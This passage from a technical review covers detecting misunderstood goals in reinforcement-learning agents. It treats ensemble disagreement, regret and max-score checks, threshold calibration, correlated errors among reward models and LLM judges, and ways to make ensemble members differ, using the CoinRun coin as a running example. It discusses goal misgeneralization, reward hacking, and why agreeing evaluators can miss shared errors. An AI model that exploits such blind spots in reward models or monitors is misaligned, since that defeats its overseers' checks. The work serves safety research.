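In the middle row, the two members give the door considerably different scores, but the agent goes to the door under both. In the last row, the agent goes to a different place under each member, but it loses almost no reward whichever place it chooses.

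Regret, like a comparison of preferences, cancels any constant that a member adds to its scores. It also cancels reward shaping of the standard form $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ is any bounded function of the state. These extra rewards sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$ over an infinite discounted trajectory, which depends only on the starting state and so is the same for every policy. Differences in scale do not cancel, so the members still need a common scale.

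The test is laborious in practice because it requires finding a good policy for every member under every new goal. Lindner and colleagues typically used five candidate policies. Once they had estimated how often each policy visits each state, they could calculate its return under any reward function as a weighted sum. An agent that receives a new instruction every minute would not have time for even five training runs per instruction. It would have to use the outcome each member scores highest in a sample, as in the table.

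Training a policy for each member can also introduce errors. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* warns that judging rewards by the policies they produce mixes faults in the reward with faults in the policy search. If the search fails for member $i$, its policy may score badly under every other member even though all the members agree about the goal. If the search fails for member $j$, the regret comes out too small, and a negative value proves that $\pi_j$ was not the best policy for $j$. A successful search can also mislead, by finding an outcome that member $i$ scores too highly because of a quirk in its training. The resulting regret is a good reason to distrust that member, but not evidence that the goal is unclear.

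A verdict based on regret holds only for the environment in which the agent computed it. In a maze with a blue door and no red window, ensemble members that interpret the instruction differently might all lead the agent to the door, and it could proceed safely. If the next maze also had a red window, those members could lead the agent to different objects, and it should flag the same instruction.

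### When every score is near zero

All these measures fail if no member associates the goal with any outcome. For example, an instruction may contain a word that never occurred in training. Members trained on success labels may then give every outcome a low probability, because most of their training pairs of states and goals were failures. If the four members give 0.01, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.02 for the most promising outcome, the standard deviation is 0.005, less than half that of the familiar goal in the earlier example, and the regret cannot exceed 0.02. Both measures therefore indicate less uncertainty about the unfamiliar goal than about a goal the ensemble has learned.

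The remedy is a second check, that at least one outcome scores high:

$$M(g)=\max_{s\in S}\bar r(s,g),$$

where $S$ is the set of sampled outcomes and $\bar r$ is the members' mean score. The agent raises a flag if the regret is too high *or* if $M(g)$ is too low. In the maze with two readings, $M(g)$ is 0.5, so a minimum of 0.3 would let that goal through and leave the regret test to catch it. Members trained on comparisons have no natural zero. For them, the check could ask whether any outcome clearly beats leaving everything as it is.

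A low maximum score can also mean that the goal is clear but unreachable. "Touch the coin" is clear in a level without a coin, yet no reachable outcome would score high. To identify such cases, engineers could also score a stored library of outcomes from many environments. If pictures of an agent touching a coin score 0.95, the ensemble members have learned something about what success looks like, and the goal is unreachable in the current level. If nothing in the library scores high either, the members have no usable interpretation of the goal, or the library is too small. The agent has reason to stop in both cases, but it should report a different problem in each.

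### Setting the thresholds

The threshold should come from familiar goals that the ensemble members did not train on. Members fit their training examples closely, so a threshold based on those examples would usually be too low and cause false alarms on ordinary new goals.

Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, set their threshold with conformal prediction, a method that ranks each new score against a calibration set. They applied it to unusual transitions between states, but the same calculation works for goals. Suppose engineers score each of $n$ held-out familiar goals by its largest regret and will accept a false-alarm rate of $\delta$. They set the threshold at the score whose rank, counting from the smallest, is $(1-\delta)(n+1)$ rounded up. With 200 goals and $\delta=5\%$, that is the 191st score,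 with nine above it. If the next familiar goal comes from the same source as the 200, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

Testing only on familiar goals cannot show how many unfamiliar goals the ensemble misses. Setting the threshold at a high percentile guarantees little. *Beyond Penalization* (2026), for example, used five models of an environment's dynamics to filter out unreliable predictions, with a threshold at the 99th percentile of the models' variance on the training data. The filter removed fewer than 5% of actions and brought no noticeable gain in the simulated running task the paper reports.

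To estimate misses, engineers can withhold some goals from training and count how many the detector fails to flag. Goals that only recombine familiar words, like Bahdanau and colleagues' held-out instructions, count as familiar, so flagging them would be a false alarm. A better test withholds every example of some word or concept. Situations such as the maze with the blue door need separate treatment because the wording is familiar and only how it applies is unclear.

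Suppose a trial with 200 familiar and 50 withheld goals gives the following results for three regret thresholds. The last column assumes that one goal in 100 is unfamiliar once the agent is in use.

| Threshold | False alarms (of 200) | Misses (of 50) | Share of flags that are correct in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 30 (15%) | 4 (8%) | 6% |
| 0.10 | 9 (4.5%) | 10 (20%) | 15% |
| 0.20 | 2 (1%) | 21 (42%) | 37% |

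Most flags are false alarms at every threshold because familiar goals are so much more common. At 0.10, for example, 10,000 goals would produce 80 correct flags and about 446 false ones. Of the three thresholds, 0.10 is best if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, but 0.05 is better if a miss is 100 times as bad.

The check on the maximum score can improve this trade-off. Suppose six of the ten goals missed at 0.10 are unanimous zeros, and the check catches all six but also flags three familiar goals that are out of reach. The detector now has 4 misses and 12 false alarms, which is no more misses than at 0.05 and fewer than half as many false alarms.

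Miss rates estimated from small trials are quite uncertain. With 10 misses among 50 withheld goals, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 33%, and it applies only to goals that resemble the withheld ones.

### Disagreement between value functions

Researchers have measured disagreement about whole goals before, but mostly with value functions. A value function estimates how much reward an agent will collect from a given state if it pursues a given goal with its current policy.

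In *Automatic Curriculum Learning through Value Disagreement*, Zhang, Abbeel and Pinto (2020) used this disagreement to choose goals for an agent to practise. They trained three value functions, computed the standard deviation of their estimates for each goal in a random batch, and picked practice goals with probability proportional to it. All three functions gave high values to easy goals and low values to goals far beyond the agent's ability. Their estimates differed most at the edge of what the agent could do, where practice helps most. Agents learned faster with this method than with the alternatives on most of 18 navigation and robotics tasks. In the maze tests, ten value functions worked no better than three.

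The hopeless goals in this scheme correspond to the unanimous zero. Skipping them helps a curriculum, but a detector of misunderstood goals that did the same would miss the cases it most needs to find. Other work on practice goals explicitly checks whether a goal is attainable. Alverio, Katz and Barbu (2022), in *Query the Agent*, discard candidates for an episode's first goal if their average estimated value is too low. Tarbouriech, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Multi-Goal Exploration*, choose the goal with the greatest estimated error among those that seem reachable within a set number of steps. They prove that this method needs close to the fewest possible exploration steps in small, fully enumerable environments.

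Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?*, relate disagreement among value functions to how densely the training data covered a goal. They wanted to give more weight to rare combinations of state and goal, but density is hard to estimate when states have many dimensions. Earlier theory suggested that an ensemble's uncertainty is roughly inversely proportional to density in small, enumerable environments, so they used the standard deviation across several value functions instead. Their robots succeeded 90.3% of the time on goals like those in the data and 67.9% on goals outside it, such as pushing a box to the untrained side of a table. The weighting accounted for 4.5 percentage points of the 67.9%.

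Neither study tests whether an agent understands a goal. In both, a goal is a target position or arrangement, and a fixed formula gives the reward when the agent comes close enough. The goal's meaning is never in doubt, so the disagreement can only concern whether the agent will reach it. Yang and colleagues' analysis fits this reading, since the most heavily weighted samples tended to be those where the agent had furthest to go.

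With a *learned* reward, disagreement between value functions would mix uncertainty about which outcomes count as success with uncertainty about how likely the agent is to reach them, because a value depends on both. Suppose four value functions estimate the chance of success as 0.9, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2, which gives a standard deviation of 0.35. They might differ on whether the agent can cross a gap to a coin, when all four count touching the coin as success. The same standard deviation could also arise when the agent can easily reach both the door and the window, and the value functions differ on which one counts.

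Reward models can separate these cases because they score the finished outcome, regardless of how hard it was to achieve. In the first case, they would all give touching the coin a high score, so the agent needs practice. In the second, their scores for the door would differ, and practice would only make the agent better at reaching a place that may be wrong. Value functions' estimates might well have differed after Bahdanau and colleagues made the red squares in their agent's world immovable, but that would have been a false alarm about the goal's meaning.

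Alverio and colleagues also object that the three value functions in Zhang and colleagues' method are separate from the agent's own network and may diverge from it, so their uncertainty is not necessarily the agent's. Alverio and colleagues instead measure disagreement with small prediction layers attached to the networks that train the agent's policy.

### Detecting unfamiliar states

Ensembles have a longer record of detecting unfamiliar *states*, with widely varying results. Researchers usually report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar case gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

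Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on three standard tasks and then changed the physics or corrupted the images. When they made the pole in a balancing task four times as long, an ensemble detected the change with an AUC of 0.993 in its best trial and 0.883 on average over five. Its best AUC was 0.91 with motion blur in the video game Pong and 0.619 on a swinging pendulum. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) also relies on disagreement within an ensemble, in this case an ensemble of the value functions that guide a policy's training.

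Some disturbances escape detectors that look at one step at a time. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* that a smudge on a robot's camera distorts a whole series of readings in a similar way, whereas earlier benchmarks mostly added fresh random noise at each step or changed a constant such as gravity. The leading detectors, one of them based on an ensemble, failed to identify noise that was correlated over time, while a detector that examined whole sequences did better.

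None of these experiments changed the goal. Nasvytis and colleagues distinguish "sensory" from "semantic" anomalies, but they use "semantic" for changes in how the environment works, such as altered gravity. Prashant and colleagues assume that the reward for each state stays the same between training and use, which rules out a change of goal. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from a definition that covers a change in any part of the loop between agent and environment, but it studies only observations, actions and transitions.

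Unfamiliar states and an uncertain goal can each occur without the other. Motion blur makes every image of a CoinRun level unfamiliar without making the goal uncertain. Moving the coin does make the goal uncertain, but the physics stays the same and the images contain the same walls, obstacles and coin, so a detector of unfamiliar states could miss the problem.

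## What agreement among reward models does not show

Moving the CoinRun coin produces a warning only if the ensemble's members learned different goals in the original levels. Suppose all four learned to reward reaching the right-hand end. In a level with the coin halfway along, they give touching the coin scores of 0.05, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.05, and they give reaching the end without it scores of 0.95, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.95. The standard deviation is about 0.007 for both outcomes, less than for the familiar goal in the earlier example. Every member scores running to the end higher, so the regret is zero. The highest mean score is 0.95, so the check for unanimous low scores raises no flag either, and the agent runs past the coin without any warning.

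A shared error is a mistake that all members of an ensemble make in the same direction. Afrin and Shihab (2026) show in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that shared errors carry over in full to the ensemble's average score but do not change how much its members disagree.

### Shared and separate errors

Afrin and Shihab study models that score replies to a prompt, but the same algebra applies to outcomes under a goal. On a common scale, member $j$'s score for outcome $s$ under goal $g$ is

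$$r_j(s,g)=q(s,g)+b_j(g)+e_j(s,g).$$

Here $q$ is the true quality of the outcome. The offset $b_j$ is the constant that member $j$ adds to every score under the goal. The error $e_j$ varies between outcomes and averages zero over the scored outcomes. Offsets that differ between members add to the disagreement, so we assume from here on that they are equal.

Each error has a part $c$ that is the same for every member and a part $u_j$ that belongs to member $j$ alone. If these parts are independent of one another, and the separate parts all have the same variance, then the error $\bar e$ in the average of $J$ scores has variance

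$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}.$$

Averaging shrinks the separate errors but does nothing to the shared one. To compute the disagreement, subtract the average score from each member's score. The true quality, the offset and $c$ all cancel, which leaves only the separate parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[D]=\frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

The same results can be written in terms of correlation, which is easier to measure. Let every member's error have variance $\sigma^2$, and let $\rho$ be the average correlation between two members' errors. The variance of the average contains $J$ variances of $\sigma^2$ and $J(J-1)$ covariances that average $\rho\sigma^2$, so

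$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\frac{J\sigma^2+J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2}{J^2}=\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right).$$

The disagreement is the average squared error of the members minus the squared error of their mean. Its expected value is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[D]=\sigma^2-\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho).$$

The two quantities always add up to $\sigma^2$. Any increase in correlation moves variance from the disagreement to the error of the average, so less of it is visible to engineers. For four members with $\sigma^2=1$, the formulas give the following values.

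| Correlation $\rho$ | Variance of the average's error | Expected disagreement | Effective members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.925 | 0.075 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The ensemble with a correlation of 0.9 has 3.7 times the error variance of the uncorrelated one but a tenth of the disagreement, so judging reliability by agreement would favor the less accurate ensemble.

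The last column is the effective ensemble size,

$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho},$$

which is the number of members with uncorrelated errors whose average would be equally accurate. Adding members can never raise it above $1/\rho$. At a correlation of 0.9, even a thousand members are worth only about 1.11.

A detector of misunderstood goals compares goals under one ensemble rather than comparing ensembles, so disagreement is more likely to work as a warning. If an unfamiliar goal makes every member's errors larger but leaves $\rho$ unchanged, the disagreement and the error of the average grow in proportion, and the warning works. It can fail if $\rho$ also rises. For example, with four members, the expected disagreement is 0.0075 both for a familiar goal with $\sigma^2=0.01$ and $\rho=0$ and for an unfamiliar goal with $\sigma^2=1$ and $\rho=0.99$. But the typical error in the average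 score is 0.05 for the familiar goal and almost 1 for the unfamiliar one.

### Why the scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

One might hope that a cleverer statistic than the variance would expose the shared part. Afrin and Shihab prove that none can, unless engineers add outside evidence or further assumptions. The argument takes a few lines:

1. Choose any function $h(s)$ that averages zero over the outcomes.
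2. Add $h$ to the true quality, so that $q$ becomes $q+h$.
3. Subtract $h$ from every member's error, so that $e_j$ becomes $e_j-h$.
4. Each score is now $(q+h)+b_j+(e_j-h)$, which equals $q+b_j+e_j$, so no score has changed.
5. The new errors still average zero, so they satisfy the same definition as the old ones. But the error of the average has changed from $\bar e$ to $\bar e-h$.

Any statistic computed from the scores takes the same value in both cases, including every measure of disagreement, regret and maximum score described so far. The function $h$ can be arbitrarily large. The requirement that it average zero is only a convention, since a constant would count as part of the offset.

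In the CoinRun example, if the intended goal was to reach the end, the true quality is 0 for touching the coin and 1 for reaching the end, and the members are right to within about 0.05. If $h$ is $+1$ for the coin and $-1$ for the end, the true quality becomes 1 for the coin and 0 for the end, as it would be if the goal had been to get the coin, and every member is wrong by about 0.95 on both outcomes. The members' scores are the same in both cases. Adding members trained on the original levels would not help to choose between the two cases, because $h$ is zero on those levels.

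Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, make a similar criticism of methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty in general. They trained an ensemble of networks to fit a curve that oscillates rapidly at one end. Regularisation, which discourages complicated fits, kept the networks from reproducing the oscillations. The ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty stayed low in that region even though its predictions were systematically wrong. The networks also estimated the noise in the data, and those estimates included some of the networks' own error.

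Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating an ensemble's uncertainty estimate as a lower bound on the uncertainty that more knowledge could remove. They also recommend checking separately for systematic error, using held-out data or expert knowledge. For the CoinRun goal, the held-out data would have to include levels with the coin in a different place than in training.

### Evidence from outside the ensemble

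Telling whether reward models that agree are right or all wrong requires a measurement of quality from outside the ensemble, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor. The anchor could be a person's judgement, an exact check such as the known answer to a maths problem, or the score of a model kept out of the ensemble. In the CoinRun example, a single human judgement might be enough. If a person sees the agent run past the coin and marks the attempt as a failure, that judgement reveals an error of 0.95 in all four members.

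Most shared errors will be harder to find because they affect only some outcomes. If 9% of an ensemble's unanimous verdicts are wrong, a person who checks 30 at random has a 94% chance of finding at least one mistake. That chance falls to 26% if 1% are wrong.

If an anchor's errors are independent of the members' errors and have variance $\tau^2$, they add $\tau^2$ to the apparent variance of the ensemble's average error and leave the members' disagreement unchanged, so they look exactly like a shared error. To remove the anchors' noise, engineers use two anchors with independent errors, measure the ensemble's error against each, and take the covariance of the two results. In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab with a true variance of 0.625, the estimate from one anchor rose from 0.621 to 1.626 as $\tau^2$ went from 0 to 1, while the estimate from two anchors stayed between 0.621 and 0.623.

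Independent anchors are hard to find, though, for the same reason that independent ensemble members are. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as candidate anchors. The two models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. An ensemble could therefore look good or bad depending on which model was used as the anchor.

Another approach replaces the anchor with assumptions. *From Many Voices to One* introduces CARE, a method that assumes the scores of several language models reflect both a hidden true quality and confounders, such as reply length, that sway several models at once. CARE estimates the two separately. By the argument above, the scores can't confirm that this separation is correct, so the result depends on whether the assumptions hold.

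### An audit of reward models

Afrin and Shihab also measured how far the errors of existing reward models overlap. In a first test, two reward models scored replies that a small language model had written to 120 prompts, and a stronger model outside the ensemble served as a proxy for true quality. The fitted values were $\sigma^2\approx0.84$ and $\rho\approx0.65$, which makes the two models equivalent to about 1.2 independent models. Averaging in the second model lowered the estimated error variance only from 0.708 to 0.696. The measured disagreement was 0.176, compared with the 0.147 that the formula predicts from the fitted values. Unequal offsets, which the formula leaves out, would raise the measured figure above the prediction.

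A larger test used four reward models built on three families of language models, with a stand-in for quality from a fourth family. The four were equivalent to 1.56 independent models when scoring replies from one small language model and 1.49 when scoring replies from another. These figures imply that the models' errors had an average correlation of a little over 0.5. Noise in the stand-in looks like error the models share, so the true correlation may be lower and the equivalent number of independent models somewhat higher.

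The third test avoided this difficulty by using GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with known answers. A small language model wrote up to 32 answers to each of 320 problems. Afrin and Shihab formed all 31 possible ensembles from five reward models and used each ensemble to pick the answer with the highest combined score. On the 120 problems reserved for the final comparison, the full ensemble, which averaged all five models, picked a correct answer 10% of the time, although about 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the candidates. It did better than single models by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8) and exaggerated the quality of the chosen answer less. None of five alternatives to the plain average, including CARE and a penalty for disagreement, picked correct answers at a reliably different rate.

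The ensembles in this test helped a little, as expected from the formulas when errors only partly overlap. The evidence is weak because the small model got only 3% of its answers right. None of the three tests included a goal that the reward models had not learned.

### Shared errors across language models

The members of a reward-model ensemble usually learn from the same comparisons, and often start from the same pretrained language model, so they can share mistakes. Models from different companies may also share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong answers. On another leaderboard,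 with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 12.7%.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a benchmark study, found an even stronger overlap. On questions that models got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

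Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent votes nine language models from seven families were worth. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 test items had 100 human labels, and the majority label counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine votes were worth 2.18 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

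All nine models gave the same answer to 319 items, and 9.1% of these unanimous answers were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Item difficulty explains only a little of this gap. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items of similar difficulty, the average correlation between the models' errors fell to 0.06. The three most correlated pairs all came from different companies, and asking the models to reason step by step increased the correlation.

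Kohli's sentence task is quite different from scoring outcomes, but the nine models were equivalent to only 1.99 independent votes, no better than before, when they had to choose the better of two replies, which is what a reward model learns to do. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same problem in newer models. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better reply 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.41 independent votes.

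Accurate models can be a good choice even when they are highly correlated, because the size of their errors also matters. Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to a group of six strong ones, which raised the group's effective size from 1.88 to 3.83. The accuracy of the majority vote rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, which was still below the 93.3% that the three models named above achieved by themselves.

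The effective size can also mislead as a measure of safety. In a controlled test, Hossain and colleagues took pairs on which a biased subgroup of models favoured the reply labelled correct, then reversed the reference labels so that this reply counted as wrong. With 20% of the labels reversed, the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective size of the ten-model group rose from 3.4 to 6.0, even though the majority's decisions had become less reliable.

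One problem is that an average correlation describes pairs of models, while a false consensus involves the whole group. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that pairwise correlations do not determine how often all models fail together. For example, suppose three models are each wrong half the time. In the first case, the number of wrong models is always zero or two, and in the second it is always one or three, with every allowed combination equally likely. The errors of any two models are uncorrelated in both cases, but all three models are wrong together a quarter of the time in the second case and never in the first.

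Chen found a gap of this kind in practice. 67 models all failed on the same 17 of 330 competition maths problems, or 5.2%, whereas estimates based on their pairwise correlations predicted 2.1–2.3%. To know how often an ensemble is unanimously wrong, engineers therefore have to count such cases against an anchor.

Models that get the same problem wrong agree only if they make the same mistake. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) shows that agreement can be good evidence when their mistakes differ. Four models from different companies answered each problem once, without seeing one another's work, and the most common answer became the group's verdict. On 30 problems from a 2024 maths competition, the models never agreed unanimously on a wrong answer. Using the group's verdict to choose among 12 attempts by one of the models gave the right answer 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for a majority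 vote among those attempts.

The results were worse on other subjects. All four models agreed on the same wrong answer to 3% of a set of graduate-level science questions, and to 14.3% of a broad set of multiple-choice questions, most of which had ten options. Liu calls the rate of unanimous error the shared-error floor, because no signal based on agreement can detect these cases. In the simplest version of Liu's model, the floor for $M$ models is

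$$s^M\,\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^M\big],$$

where $p$ is the chance that a model answers a given problem correctly and $s$ is the chance that a wrong model falls for the most tempting wrong answer. A maths problem has countless possible wrong answers, so $s$ is small and the floor is close to zero.

An undetermined goal may have only one or two likely misreadings. In CoinRun, reward models that miss the intended goal will probably all reward going right. If $s$ is close to 1, the members agree in nearly every case where they are all wrong. Training members to differ is an attempt to lower $s$.

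## Making reward models differ where the data leave the goal open

In 2021 Stuart Armstrong offered a small payment for references to a neural-network design that could produce two rewards, "get the coin" and "go right", from the original CoinRun data alone. He ruled out methods that begin with a list of candidate rewards or features such as the coin. One commenter pointed to the ensemble that Christiano and colleagues had used, but doubted that it would be diverse enough to learn both rewards. The commenter argued that measuring differences inside the networks might help, but that comparing the members' predictions probably wouldn't, because the two rewards give the same predictions on the original levels.

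### Why members settle on the same feature

The main reason for doubt is simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple functions. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) call a feature simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to make the best use of it. They stacked pairs of images so that one class always showed a handwritten 0 with a car and the other a 1 with a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class, but the networks used only the digit. Their performance fell to chance when the digits were shuffled between images, and hardly changed when the vehicles were. On some synthetic data, networks relied on the simplest feature even though it allowed at most 95% accuracy and more complex ones allowed 100%.

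"Go right" is plausibly a simpler reward than "get the coin", since it depends on the agent's position and doesn't require recognising a small object that could be anywhere. If so, giving each ensemble member a different random seed changes its initial weights but not its bias towards the simpler reward.

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, tested this with collages of four images, each of which identified the class: a digit, a house number, an item of clothing, and an animal or vehicle. They trained 32 networks that differed only in their random seeds and repeated the experiment five times. Every network used the digit and did no better than chance when only one of the other images was informative.

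These demonstrations use artificial pictures because features are easier to define in them, as Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. They establish simplicity bias rigorously, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

In reinforcement learning, the random seed alone sometimes changes which object an agent prefers. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, simplified the maze in which Langosco and colleagues had trained an agent to reach a yellow line. They trained 100 agents that differed only in the seed, which set the network's starting weights and the training levels. When the agents chose between a red line and a yellow gem, most of them strongly preferred the gem. When the line was green, many preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Screens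 make yellow by mixing red and green, and the agents had apparently learned to find the yellow line through one of these colour channels or the other, more or less arbitrarily.

Different random seeds may therefore be enough to make the ensemble members differ when two readings of a goal are about equally easy to learn. If each of four members were equally likely to learn either reading, all four would learn the same one only 12.5% of the time. But if only 2% of training runs produced the less common reading, an ensemble of four would include it about 8% of the time. Some readings are even rarer. Of the 512 agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

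### From new seeds to a similarity penalty

No published experiment appears to compare all the ways of making ensemble members differ, but the available results suggest a rough order.

Changing only the seeds of the final layers probably makes ensemble members differ the least, because they still share the network that extracts features from the input. In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) trained five image classifiers that differed only in their last two layers, which used different seeds. On slightly corrupted photographs, the five gave 1.09 distinct answers on average, where 1 means that all of them agree. Varying the training settings as well raised this only to 1.11. *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, by Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), adds the output of a fixed random network to each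 member to stop members with a shared base from converging. It then uses a few new labels to reweight the members.

Members can differ more if training changes more of the network. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison of reward models that share a language model. Members protected better against reward hacking, where a policy exploits errors in the reward model, when each had its own LoRA adapters (small sets of trainable weights inserted into the language model) rather than only its own final layer.

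Resampling could help if the data contained a single CoinRun level with the coin in a new place, since each bootstrap sample has about a 37% chance of leaving that level out. With four ensemble members, there is an 82% chance that some are trained on that level and others aren't. However, one example may be too little to overcome simplicity bias.

Separate pretraining goes further, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that it made better ensembles of reward models than new seeds for fine-tuning alone.

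The evidence on different architectures is mixed. Teney and colleagues state that changing the architecture has no effect on simplicity bias. But *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes two architectures that favour different rules for classifying the same photographs, and suggests giving each ensemble member its own architecture and pretraining.

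Changing the inputs can be very effective. When Teney and colleagues randomised three of the four images in each training collage, the network learned to use the remaining one, even if it was the hardest. Engineers could similarly hide the agent's position from one of the CoinRun reward models. But they would first have to suspect that position is a misleading feature, and Armstrong's request excluded that kind of prior knowledge.

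A penalty on similarity does not require such a list. It changes the training objective so that ensemble members have to both fit the labelled data and differ from one another.

### DivDis: differing on unlabelled data

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduced DivDis, a method that trains one network with several output layers, or heads. The heads learn to fit labelled data from the original setting and to make different predictions on unlabelled data from the new one.

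For $N$ heads $f_1,\dots,f_N$, with predictions $\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_N$, training minimises

$$\sum_i \mathcal L_{\text{fit}}(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\ne j} I(\hat y_i;\hat y_j)+\lambda_2\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big).$$

The first term is the usual classification loss on the labelled data. The second is the mutual information between each pair of heads on the unlabelled data,

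$$I(\hat y_i;\hat y_j)=\sum_{a,b}p(\hat y_i=a,\hat y_j=b)\,\ln\frac{p(\hat y_i=a,\hat y_j=b)}{p(\hat y_i=a)\,p(\hat y_j=b)},$$

which is zero if knowing one head's prediction gives no information about the other's. The optional third term keeps the proportion of each label that a head predicts close to an expected proportion $p(y)$, so that a head can't satisfy the penalty by giving every example the same label. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the two penalties.

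Lee and colleagues use mutual information instead of plain disagreement because a head can maximise disagreement by reversing another head's answer on every unlabelled example while still relying on the same feature.

CoinRun illustrates the difference. Suppose the unlabelled outcomes are split equally among four kinds: the agent touches the coin at the end of the level, touches it elsewhere, reaches the end without touching it, or does neither. The table compares pairs of heads on this balanced mix, then on a set containing only the second and third kinds, where the goals conflict.

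| Unlabelled outcomes | What the two heads reward | Mutual information | Outcomes on which they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced mix | End, end | 0.69 | 100% |
| Balanced mix | End, opposite of end | 0.69 | 0% |
| Balanced mix | End, coin | 0 | 50% |
| Conflicts only | End, end | 0.69 | 100% |
| Conflicts only | End, coin | 0.69 | 0% |

DivDis favours the pair of heads we want on the balanced mix. If the data contain only conflicts, it penalises that pair as heavily as two identical heads, because each head's answer determines the other's.

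To choose a head after training, DivDis ranks the unlabelled examples by the total difference between the heads' predictions, obtains labels for the top few, and keeps the head that gets the most right. Most of the experiments used two heads and 16 labels, although one label was enough for the pictures of digits and vehicles.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on bird photographs. In the labelled pictures, every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land, so a classifier could get the labels right from the background alone. They measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. DivDis scored 82.4%, and an ordinary ensemble of two networks scored 34.8%. Using extra labels to pick the better of the two networks raised the ensemble's score only to 36.0%, so the improvement came mainly from training the heads to differ.

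The improvement can be much smaller when the ambiguity occurs naturally. In one collection of chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already had a drain in place, so a classifier could learn to detect the drain instead. For patients without a drain, DivDis raised the AUC only from 0.717 to 0.737. It did better on images of lymph-node tissue from a hospital absent from the labelled data, where its accuracy was 90.4%, compared with 86.7% for the best alternative.

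These experiments all concern classification, but a reward model trained on success labels is also a classifier. Each head could estimate whether an outcome meets the stated goal, with the mutual information computed separately for each goal. A detector could use the heads' disagreement as its warning, and the outcomes they disagree on most would be natural choices to show a person. Nobody appears to have tested DivDis in this form.

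### Penalising similar gradients

The method of Teney and colleagues needs no unlabelled data from the new setting. It compares the members' input gradients, which describe how much a member's output changes when each part of its input changes slightly. For members $g_1$ and $g_2$ and a training example with features $h$, the similarity is

$$\delta_{12}(h)=\nabla_h g_1(h)\cdot\nabla_h g_2(h),$$

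where each gradient is that of the member's highest class score. Training adds $\lambda\,\delta$ to the usual loss for every pair of members and every training example.

Suppose a reward model had two inputs, one for progress towards the coin and one for progress towards the end of the level. A model that used only the coin would have the gradient $(1,0)$, and one that used only the end would have $(0,1)$. Their similarity would be 0, while two models that both used only the end would have a similarity of 1. The penalty can distinguish a pair that uses different inputs from a pair that uses the same one, even on the original levels, where all the models give the same scores. This is close to what the commenter had suggested to Armstrong. Real networks receive pixels, which make the two kinds of progress harder to separate.

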